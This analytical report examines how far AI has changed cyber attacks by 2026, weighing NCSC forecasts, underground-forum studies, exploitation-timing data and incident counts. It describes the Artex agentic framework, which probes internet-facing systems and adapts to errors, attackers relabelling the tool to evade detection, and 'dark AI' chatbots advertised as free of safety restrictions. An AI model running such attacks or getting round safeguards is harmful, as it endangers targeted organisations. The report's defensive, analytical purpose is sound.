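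They also deny that gangs are short of victims. When the Cl0p group exploited one flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims, it apparently struggled to deal with them all. Suppose a gang can break into 50 companies a month but has the staff to negotiate with only ten. Using AI to double the number of break-ins would add nothing to its income, but using it to double the number of negotiations could double that income.

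Lyne and MacColl recognise that this example also limits how reassuring the argument is. They think AI may matter most after the break-in. A group called FulcrumSec has already used a language model to search stolen data for material to use against a victim in negotiations. In March 2026 criminals opened Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for data from ransomware attacks, where a gang could profit again from files it stole years ago. British police found in 2024 that the LockBit gang had kept stolen data even when victims paid. This fits the NCSC's view that AI improves existing operations, but the agency expects more and faster attacks, while Lyne and MacColl expect criminals to earn more from the access they already have.

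### What criminals tell each other about AI

The fullest evidence for the sceptics comes from criminals' own conversations. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums for words connected with AI. They kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely: 300 from a random sample, 300 from a sample spread across topics, and 2,603 that an AI model had identified as being about coding with AI. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant, and the researchers found the random samples a better guide to what forum members did. They later added discussions up to 10 July 2026.

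Hughes and his co-authors compared the evidence with two extreme possibilities. In the "stand-alone complex", one person buys a packaged, automated system that does the work of a criminal gang and lets it run. In "vibercrime", people use AI to help with their code, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. The forums looked far more like the second. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware on sale with a language model built into it. Forum users were very excited about "dark AI", meaning chatbots advertised as free of safety restrictions, but hardly anyone described a success with one. The apparent developers of one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

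Beginners gained little because cybercrime had already become easy for them. Someone who wants to knock a website offline can rent a service to do it, and someone who wants malware can copy a script. Neither has to write code, so a tool that writes code removes a barrier that was already mostly gone. The main constraint on criminal businesses is tedious work such as running servers, handling customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. New members also come to cybercrime forums for company, and many dislike the idea of learning from a chatbot.

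AI helped more in fraud and other schemes that were already largely automated. Defenders catch mass-produced messages and fake accounts partly by their repetitive patterns, and AI can vary the text enough to hide those patterns. Romance fraudsters used cloned voices to win trust, although some complained that they were losing victims to romantic chatbots.

In 2026 forum members began using Anthropic's Claude widely for ordinary programming. People who were already skilled benefited, while novices complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Many people announced a finished project and then found that nobody would pay for it. The researchers advise policymakers not to panic. They credit the AI companies' safety restrictions with slowing criminals down, since by late 2024 most tricks for getting round the restrictions stopped working within about a week.

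These findings support the NCSC's judgement that AI mainly increases what skilled people can do. They fit less well with the agency's 2024 warning that AI lowers the barrier for novices, which the Five Eyes officials repeated in June.

The study covers open forums, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show what closed groups or the larger gangs are doing. They answer that if AI had made a real difference, somebody would by now be selling tools or lessons on the forums. This inference is reasonable for products that earn more when sold widely. It is weaker for new vulnerabilities, which lose their value once others know about them, and for the attack frameworks the NCSC described in November, which people can get for free. The data also end four months before the NCSC's November warning.

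*AI in the underground*, by Sophos, which sells security products, describes malware and other tools that criminals advertise as AI-enabled, but Sophos did not check whether they worked as claimed. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* presents a 2025 study with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Its researchers agreed that criminal use was at an early stage but saw widespread evidence that it was accelerating substantially, particularly in areas such as financial crime. This conflicts less with the findings of Hughes and his co-authors than it seems to, because they also found most of the change in fraud and little in hacking.

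### Who profits from alarm

Sceptics often attribute the alarm to the interests of those who raise it. Saxe suspects that many warnings about Mythos are implicit advertisements for the author's product. Hughes and his co-authors write that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. They also argue that AI companies benefit from calling their technology dangerous, because this makes it look powerful, which attracts investors, and may lead to regulations that only large companies can afford to follow.

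The sceptics' best example is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Its subtitle referred to a world in which AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in November 2025 after the security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed it for lack of evidence.

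Government agencies also have interests. Martin reported that the NCSC's review came with £130 million for two AI defence programmes. Guo and Li (2026) quote Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. Xiao dismissed the review's claims about China as grandstanding and accused Western countries of leading the way in turning AI into a weapon.

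A vested interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The AI Security Institute has no product to sell, and its tests supported Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding the model, although it gained a lot of publicity. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, gives the company some credit in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, where he calls the decision admirable restraint and argues that an unreliable system can still be dangerous. The Five Eyes officials' advice was also unlikely to help the security industry sell more products, since they told organisations that success would not come from having the most tools.

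Sceptics can have interests too. Hugging Face benefits if people believe that small open-weight models are as good as Anthropic's, and Xiao's company is Chinese. Asking whether outsiders can test a claim is more useful than asking who gains from it. Outsiders could test the MIT paper, and its claims did not hold up. They can repeat much of the work on Mythos. The NCSC has a harder time answering the charge of self-interest because some of its evidence is secret.

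### Five questions that divide them

| Question | AI transforms attack | NCSC | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are attacks rising because of AI? | AI already increases the scale of threats, and capabilities will change fundamentally within months | In early November 2026 exploitation had not risen in step with the discovery of flaws; later that month the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. An unprecedented rise in incidents may follow | Fraud has changed somewhat, hacking very little |
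| Are the methods new, and can AI work alone? | Yes, AI finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself | Mostly old methods, with people in charge | Old methods and old business models |
| Will the attackers change? | Yes, as barriers fall and the tools spread | Goals stay the same, and skilled operators gain most | The same people, with little help for novices |
| Who gains more? | Attackers may have the cost advantage | Defenders keep a structural advantage if they invest | Attackers gain too little for AI to decide the matter |
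| What should be done? | The basics, urgently, and AI for defence | The basics, faster, and AI for defence | Keep safety restrictions on AI models and watch fraud and stolen data |

Few people's statements all fit in one column. Horne signed the June warning, but in November he said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", which is consistent with Saxe's view. His colleague David Chismon wrote in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, which is closer to the first column than to the NCSC's own.

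The practical disagreement is mainly about how to spend additional money. A company that expects attacks through flaws nobody has yet discovered cannot rely on patching, and should spend more on isolating its important systems and recovering quickly. One that agrees with Lyne and MacColl would worry more about how much data it keeps, because a gang with a language model can now find the damaging parts of it. Hughes and his co-authors would have governments focus on the use of AI to harass people, particularly women, which they consider a more urgent problem than its effect on traditional cybercrime.

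## How the NCSC's forecasts of 2024 and 2025 have fared

The NCSC published two assessments of AI before the one of November 2026. The first, dated 24 January 2024, covered the two years to January 2026. The second, dated 7 May 2025, covers the period to 2027, so it is still too early to judge some of its forecasts.

### The forecasts and their wording

The main forecast in the NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, was that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". The agency expected this to come from improved versions of existing methods, above all social engineering, and from faster analysis of stolen data. It assumed no breakthrough would produce "transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society as a whole.

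The agency also estimated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at five stages of an intrusion. It expected novices to get a "significant uplift" in phishing and password theft, from a low base, but no help in moving from the first machine to the rest of a network. It saw only a "realistic possibility" that AI would give even the most capable states better malware and exploits. Advanced uses of AI would require good training data, expertise and money, and the NCSC thought attackers were unlikely to achieve them before 2025.

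In May 2025 the NCSC judged that the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. Sixteen months earlier it had expected only limited gains in this area. It also judged that AI would almost certainly further shorten the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation, which was already only a few days. There would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large proportion that do not, partly because the chance of everyone having AI for defence by 2027 was remote. The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, so skilled people would have to "remain in the loop".

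The NCSC's press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, stated that AI developers "will almost certainly" put early release before security, whereas the assessment described only "a risk" that they would. In November 2026, the press release again made a stronger claim than the analysts did.

### How soon attackers exploit a disclosed flaw

The forecast about time is the easiest to test, because several companies measure how long attackers take to exploit a flaw. Most count from the day the flaw gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts to the earliest evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the timing for flaws first exploited in 2025 was "highly consistent" with 2024. But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median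 delay fell from 120 days to 80 in the next six months.

That sounds like a success for the NCSC, but the detailed counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) complicate it:

| Delay from publication to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (exploited by the day of publication) | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
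| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited before publication or within a month after it rose only from 38% to 39%. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old when attackers first used them. That could have happened without any attacker working faster, because 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months.

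Among exploited flaws, however, the share first exploited 1 to 31 days after publication rose from 9% to 15%, which supports the forecast. In that period, defenders and attackers both know about the flaw and race each other. Six months of 2026 had almost as many of these cases as the whole of 2025. Changes in reporting may account for some of the increase. A third of the 2026 flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and two companies that catalogue flaws in WordPress add-ons were the first to report 90 of the 495.

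Google's Mandiant division, which investigates break-ins, reports more dramatic figures. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean time to exploitation in 2025 at about −7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average about a week before a patch existed. In the same series, the mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Nearly all of the fall came before the NCSC's May 2025 forecast.

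A mean is also sensitive to extreme cases. Suppose that attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch, and that a spy agency secretly uses a tenth for 115 days before its patch comes out. The mean is

(9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10 = −7 days

although a company that always patched within four days would have been in time for nine of the ten. Kutscher takes the negative figure to mean that exploitation "routinely" comes before the patch, which a mean alone cannot establish.

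Other companies report delays of days or hours. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median delay fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. However, Rapid7 measures the delay up to when the US government adds a flaw to its official list of exploited vulnerabilities, so faster listing would also shorten it. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) gives a Rapid7 average of three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from Rapid7's analysis of the same quarter.

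The shortest times to exploitation come from narrower samples. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws, of which attackers tried 85% within 30 days of publication, more than twice VulnCheck's share. CrowdSec's software needs a detection rule for each flaw, so its sample probably leans towards new and popular ones, while VulnCheck also counts forgotten flaws first exploited after four years. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that attacks came within 48 hours for 91% of the exploited flaws CrowdStrike observed that had public exploit code, which are the easiest to attack.

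### Why the datasets disagree

The most alarming series comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website that fits a curve to each year's median delay and extends it into the future. By March 2026, it showed the delay falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years (Jericho, 2026, *Zero Day Clock*). Jericho, who works on VulnDB, a rival database, thinks the chart reflects skewed data more than a change in attackers' behaviour. Almost nobody tracked exploitation systematically in 2018, so an attack from that time may have been recorded years late, making the delay look longer than it was.

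The starting dates are also unreliable. CVE does not record when a flaw first became public. In an extreme case, people knew of a flaw in the email program Sendmail in 1983, but its CVE entry does not show this. When an entry appears late, an attack that came after disclosure can look like a zero-day. The Clock counted 320 zero-days in 2024, and VulnDB counted 89.

Any series that groups flaws by year of publication will also tend to show shorter delays before exploitation in recent years, even if attackers are no faster, because there has been less time to exploit the newer flaws. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw published in 2018, but by December 2026 a flaw published in January 2026 cannot have a delay of more than 11 months. VulnCheck's medians avoid this problem because they group flaws by the year of first exploitation.

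Jericho also noticed that the website defined the end of the delay both as confirmed exploitation and as the moment an exploit becomes available. AI has made the second definition less meaningful. VulnCheck (2026) associated much of the growth in published exploits in 2025 with AI-generated code, some of which does not work. If the delay is measured to the moment code appears, it would shrink even if attackers were no faster.

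Even if the Clock's numbers are right, they are weak evidence of AI's effect. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* gives the Clock's medians as 771 days for 2018 and 84 for 2021, so most of the fall happened before ChatGPT was released.

The catalogues also differ in how many exploited flaws they count. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counts 495. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), from the company that owns VulnDB, gives 239, compared with 82 on the US government's list.

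On balance, the NCSC was right that attackers often need only days to exploit a vulnerability, but it is less clear that AI has shortened that time since May 2025. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Garrity, whose data end three months earlier, called the impact "real but modest". The two sources disagree less about discovery. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reported that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026.

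### The gap between organisations

Testing the forecast of a digital divide requires data on how quickly organisations patch. Poireault (2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use, in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, which covers 10,000 organisations over four years, finds that the share of critical flaws still open after 7 and after 30 days has risen, while their number has grown 6.5-fold.

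Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports even worse figures from the security company Detectify. Among 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws had been open for at least 90 days. But a snapshot of open flaws makes firms look slower to fix them than they are, because it leaves out flaws already fixed. If a firm fixes 99 flaws within a day and leaves one open for a year, a snapshot will usually show only that one, and for most of the year it will be over 90 days old.

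All this is good evidence that defenders as a group are slow, but averages cannot show whether the best organisations are pulling away from the rest, which is what a divide would mean. Some gap between well-kept and neglected systems has always existed, and the NCSC never said how wide it would have to become to count as a divide.

### The scores

The table compares nine of the forecasts with events up to December 2026.

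| Forecast | Stated probability | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks by January 2026 | Almost certain (95% to just under 100%) | Attackers adopted AI, but no public figure isolates the attacks it added | Too vague to score |
| 2024: novices will gain significantly in simple operations such as targeted phishing | Almost certain | Beginners on open forums described little benefit from AI | Not borne out, on limited evidence |
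| 2024: attackers will achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely (25% to 35%) | Malware that consults AI models while running features in accounts of 2025 | Borne out, as far as is publicly known |
| 2025: help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities will be the most significant AI development | Highly likely (80% to 90%) | AI found flaws in bulk, and disclosures doubled | Borne out |
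| 2025: attackers will exploit AI systems as a new way in | Almost certain | Attackers exploited flaws in AI products | Borne out |
| 2025: AI will further shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation | Almost certain | Several measures fell, but the share within a month barely changed | Not yet due |
| 2025: a digital divide will open | Almost certain | Patching is slow, with no measure of the gap | Too vague to score |
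| 2025: critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | No public measure | Too vague to score |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks will arrive by 2027 | Unlikely (25% to 35%) | AI does more of the work, but people still direct most attacks | Not yet due |

"By 2027" has the same ambiguity as "by 2028". If it means the start of the year, two of these forecasts reach their deadline within a month. So far, Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* is consistent with the last of these forecasts.

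The agency's best forecast is the one about vulnerabilities. It came 11 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when most discussion of AI and crime was still about phishing. It has been more accurate about discovery than about exploitation. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The forecast that AI systems would be targets was a safer one, and Garrity confirmed it by finding 28 exploited flaws in AI products.

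The NCSC's forecast about novices is the one most likely to have been wrong. If "almost certain" forecasts are at least 95% likely to come true, no more than one in 20 should fail, so even one failure in so short a list would matter. But the evidence against this forecast comes from a study of open forums by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, which is stronger on coding than on phishing. Novices who use AI to write better phishing emails have no reason to post about it.

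Social engineering overall has also developed differently from what the 2024 assessment might suggest. In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025, while phone phishing rose to 11%. Kutscher links the fall to better automated filters. It may well be that AI made each email more convincing, as the NCSC predicted, but that filters improved even more.

### Why so many forecasts escape a verdict

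In January 2024 the NCSC did not say how many attacks there were, so there is no baseline for measuring an increase. It also set no threshold, so even one extra attack would satisfy the wording. The agency did say that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". This is a poor indicator because it counts any such increase as evidence of AI use, even if something else caused it.

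Attacks can become faster for reasons other than AI. Many criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another gang. According to Kutscher, the median time before the second gang took over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang had started installing the second one's software during the break-in. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

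The NCSC was soon describing its main forecast as something already happening. Its *Annual Review 2024* (2024) described criminals as already "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, the NCSC's press release for a speech by Horne, uses nearly the same words, also in the present tense. ISMS.online later wrote that many of the 2024 predictions had come true. They may have, but many of them described trends that had already begun.

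Correct forecasts of that kind are only weak evidence that a forecaster is well informed. Suppose a well-informed agency gets them right 97% of the time, and someone who merely assumes current trends will continue gets them right 90% of the time. Each correct forecast then multiplies the odds that the forecaster is well informed by 0.97 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.08. Six correct forecasts in a row would raise the probability from 50% to only 61%. The forecast about vulnerabilities deserves more weight because it departed from the agency's earlier view.

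### What changed from one assessment to the next

The NCSC predicted in 2024 that AI would increase the "volume" and "impact" of attacks, in 2025 that it would increase their "frequency and intensity", and in 2026 that it would increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile operations. The central sentence now describes only how attackers work and no longer mentions harm to victims. The stated probability has also dropped from "almost certain" to "highly likely", even though AI has become far more capable. The agency may have become more careful, or it may have chosen a lower probability only because the new sentence covers more.

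The NCSC's main concern has also changed. In 2024 it was phishing that leads to ransomware, and in 2025 the exploitation of unpatched systems and the divide between organisations. In 2026 the agency put more stress on neglected technology and on states. Neither earlier assessment named a country, but Constantin quotes the 2026 review on China and Russia and reports that the NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure.

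The agency has become more hopeful about defence. In 2024 it wrote only that AI would offset some of the threat and that the extent needed more study. By 2026, Martin reported, it expected defenders to keep a structural advantage, provided they invest. All three texts describe a need for skilled people in advanced attacks.

The NCSC has predicted the direction of change better than its pace. In 2024 it thought attackers would need good data to train their own models, but by November 2026 it was describing attackers who use cheap models that anyone can download. It replaced each of its first two assessments after about a year and a half. Four weeks after publishing the third, it announced a "major step change" in what AI can do. Its forecasts for 2028 are therefore more reliable about which problems will grow than about how soon.

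## Whether AI-assisted attacks are rising

Nobody publishes a full count of cyber attacks on Britain, which is one reason it was so hard to check forecasts that attacks would increase. The nearest substitute is the NCSC's caseload, which includes only the attacks the agency learns about. Its main figures moved in different directions last year. In the table, the figures for the year to August 2025 come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* and those for the following year from Constantin.

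| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed the NCSC's support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

The last row depends on how the NCSC grades incidents, and there are good reasons to doubt that it graded them the same way in both years. Taken at face value, the row shows that serious attacks became much rarer in the same year that AI models became able to find software flaws in bulk.

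### What counts as nationally significant

The NCSC and the police sort incidents into six categories, of which the top three count as "nationally significant". Jersey Evening Post's *Cyber security agencies overhaul grading system for online attacks* describes the scheme as it was in 2018. A category one incident is a national emergency that causes lasting disruption to essential services or threatens national security. Category two incidents seriously affect central government or a large part of the population, and category three incidents seriously affect a large organisation or a local authority. The other three categories cover smaller incidents.

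The NCSC's incident team grades incidents by judgement, considering how severe each one is and what it could do to the UK, partly to decide where to send staff, according to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023). The boundary between categories three and four matters most for the total. CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* states that only 18 of the 204 incidents in 2025 were "highly significant", the name for category two, so most of the rest were in category three. A slightly stricter view of what counts as a serious impact on a large organisation could move dozens of incidents out of the headline figure.

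It is unclear whether the NCSC changed the categories, or how it applies them, in 2026, but a remark by Horne suggests that something changed. At a conference in April 2026, according to TechRound, he said the number of nationally significant incidents had stayed "fairly steady" since the previous review, which counted 204. At that review's rate of 17 a month, the NCSC would have had 119 by the end of March, seven months into the new review year, but it counted only 80 for all twelve months. Either Horne was speaking loosely or the agency later graded some of those incidents differently.

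Regrading cannot explain everything, because the number of incidents that needed support also fell, by 92. But all of that fall was in the top three categories, and incidents below them rose from 225 to 257.

The jump the year before was just as odd. Nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 while total incidents stayed roughly flat, so their share rose from about a fifth to 48%. In 2026 the share fell back to 24%. The year to August 2025 looks like the exception, whether because there were unusually many serious attacks or because the team gave incidents higher severity ratings.

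Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports on a lecture Horne gave at RUSI. He said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the twelve months to May 2026, and could link about 75% of them to hostile states. That total is hard to reconcile with only 80 nationally significant incidents of every kind in a largely overlapping year, unless many of the 200 were minor or affected only suppliers.

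None of these figures was meant to measure the use of AI. The categories grade harm, so one very damaging attack by people without AI outweighs a thousand failed attempts by AI agents. The review's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways doesn't show whether AI was involved either, because an intruder who exploits a faulty web application goes into the same group whether a person or an AI agent found the fault. The review year also ended on 31 August 2026, just before the NCSC began to see the increase it reported in November.

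### Record patching without a matching rise in attacks

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the number of known software flaws grew much faster than the number of attacks. Martin reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin wrote on 3 November that experts still had not seen one, although officials took the surge in discovered flaws as evidence that AI was already transforming security.

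The number of flaws found can rise without a rise in attacks. If a software maker uses AI to find a flaw before any attacker does, the result is another patch and perhaps no attack. Attackers would also need enough staff to exploit more flaws, and Lyne and MacColl doubt that ransomware gangs are short of ways to break in. Delay may also explain some of the gap. A company can take weeks to notice a break-in and more weeks to investigate it, so the evidence available to an official in early November partly reflects attacks from September.

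Data from outside the British government also show no surge in the first half of the year. VulnCheck found that attackers began exploiting flaws at a rate only 12% higher than in 2025, even though the number of published flaws grew. However, VulnCheck counts exploited flaws, and attackers may use a single flaw against one organisation or thousands.

New Zealand's own NCSC, which publishes incident counts every quarter, recorded 1,131 incidents in the last quarter of 2025 (*quarter four cyber security insights 2025*) and 1,164 in the first quarter of 2026 (*Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*). The increase is 33 incidents, or 3%. If incidents happened independently, chance alone would change a count of this size by about 38 from one quarter to the next, on average. The figures are consistent with no change in the underlying rate.

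Financial losses in the same reports fell from NZ$12.4 million to NZ$3.2 million, then rose by 76% to NZ$5.6 million the next quarter. A few large frauds can change a quarterly total substantially.

Both series end before the attack frameworks that worried the NCSC in November came into wide use, so they cannot be used to check what the agency reported about the autumn. They are useful as a baseline, and they make it less likely that AI had already caused a large increase in attacks by the spring.

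### The "marked rise" since September

The NCSC changed its position on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post by an incident handler, the agency's lead data scientist and David Chismon. They wrote that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC about incidents in which attackers used agentic attack frameworks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access.

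The NCSC says that, besides being cheap and persistent, these frameworks work faster than a human attacker without them, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the attackers tried to exploit weaknesses across an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the intruder a foothold from which a person or an AI agent could continue.

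The frameworks are also noisy, making so many attempts that security software easily notices them. The NCSC warned that this may change if developers of future frameworks prioritize stealth. Even a noisy attack can succeed if no one reads the alarm in time. For example, an intruder who needs three hours and sets off an alarm at 2 a.m. will finish before the first employee arrives at 9.

This post and the statements of early November, three weeks apart, measure different things, so both can be true of September and October even though they seem to conflict. Suppose that AI agents carry out 10 of the 1,000 attacks on British organisations in August, and that by October they carry out 60. AI-assisted attacks have risen sixfold. If the extra 50 are additional attacks, the total has risen by 5%, which hardly anyone would notice. If the same criminals have only changed their tools, the total hasn't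 risen at all.

The attackers used weaknesses that were not new and were different from those on the patch lists. The NCSC's examples were a forgotten key (a kind of password for software) and an unprotected interface between programs. Organisations create such weaknesses by mistake, and software makers cannot patch them. Attacks of this kind could increase without any rise in the exploitation of newly discovered flaws, so the November rise does not confirm the fear caused by the surge in discoveries.

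Reports of the post give no figure for the rise. "Marked" is not a yardstick term, and the starting point was probably low, because the most prominent of the frameworks had been public only since the summer. An increase from three cases a month to fifteen would be marked, as would one from 300 to 1,500. The post also confirmed a forecast by one of its authors, Chismon, who had predicted on 21 September that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. That is no reason to disbelieve the post, but it makes evidence from other sources more valuable.

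### Artex and the attack on the European Commission

Most of the outside evidence concerns Artex, which the NCSC named as the predominant framework. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026 as a tool for authorised testing. On 8 October he said that malicious actors had abused it, and he denied responsibility for their crimes. He later removed it, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

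The FBI issued an alert about the tool on 13 November. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that criminals and states were using it against government agencies and companies in sectors that included finance, energy, healthcare and telecommunications. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (the kind of control an administrator has) in under three hours. The phrase "some intrusions" leaves open how typical this was. The FBI presumably chose striking examples for a warning and left out slow or failed attacks.

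Microsoft said Chinese state-backed attackers had used Artex against ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Amazon found groups linked to China stealing the credentials that customers use to pay for AI models, then using that access to search for more credentials. The victims were paying for the AI, which partly explains why the NCSC regards these attacks as so cheap. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Hacker News, adds that the security company CrowdStrike traced an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group using Artex.

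The best-known victim is the European Commission. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that Commission staff detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October. For more than ten days, the attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption.

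The Commission confirmed the attack on 19 November, four weeks after detecting it and only after Politico had reported it. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. Politico reported that CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, had identified it as Artex. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand, although the Commission had notified some affected individuals. The investigation was still open.

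The case is good evidence that attackers could use an AI framework to disrupt a large, well-funded institution, but weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed. A capable human team might have found the same weakness, perhaps more slowly. The Commission had already disclosed two other cyber incidents in 2026, in January and March, and officials have not linked either to the October attack.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to all such tools. It described a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" on government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world, with campaigns running since at least October, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI named no victims and, as ThreatRoundup notes, did not give the number of incidents. Switzerland's cyber security centre has confirmed five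 attacks involving AI agents, which is one of the few official counts.

Counts of the tool itself have been larger. The FBI's November alert cited the security company Censys, which found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. A later count, from data covering June to 24 November, found 8,427. Of these, 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool, so the withdrawal did not stop people from installing it. Interest in the tool grew quickly, but these counts can't be converted into a number of attacks, because researchers and professional testers also run Artex, one person can run several panels, and panels behind a firewall are not counted.

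Together these cases are strong evidence that attackers used AI agents more in the autumn than before. CERT-EU, the Swiss authorities, Amazon, Microsoft and the NCSC see different networks, and all reported cases within a short period. Nobody has published enough to say whether the increase makes up 1% of serious attacks or 20%.

### How investigators recognise AI

Investigators rarely see the AI model that an attacker used. The model runs on the attacker's own machine or an AI company's servers, and the victim's records contain only what reached the victim's systems. Investigators have to infer whether and how the attacker used AI from several kinds of trace.

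The easiest sign to use is the name "artex", which can appear in file names or in the short label that programs usually send to describe themselves when they connect to a website. Finding it is fairly good evidence, but an attacker can change the label, so its absence means little. The FBI warned that some attackers may replace it with words that suggest an authorised security test.

Behaviour is harder to disguise. According to the FBI, AI agents make decisions faster than people, quickly alter failed requests, and move straight to new credentials. They may also create several accounts within seconds. The altered requests are probably the most useful sign. Ordinary attack software, which criminals have used for decades, is just as fast but tends to repeat a fixed list of attempts, whereas an agent can read an error message and adapt its next attempt to it. A skilled person with good scripts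 can do that too, but more slowly, so investigators are judging speed and flexibility together.

The FBI also published 102 internet addresses that it had linked to the attacks. It advised organisations to check them against current data before blocking any, because cloud companies reassign addresses and an innocent customer may now have one that an attacker used in October.

Investigators learn most when they get access to the attackers' own systems. The FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that the attackers mostly ran it with Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. The FBI could not have learned this from a victim's records. AI companies can search their customers' activity for signs of hacking, but they cannot see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine.

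If investigators rely on behaviour alone, even a good test can produce a misleading total. Suppose AI agents carry out 50 of every 1,000 attacks. A test recognises 90% of them, but also wrongly flags 10% of the other attacks, because some ordinary software behaves in a similar way. The test then flags

50 × 0.9 + 950 × 0.1 = 140

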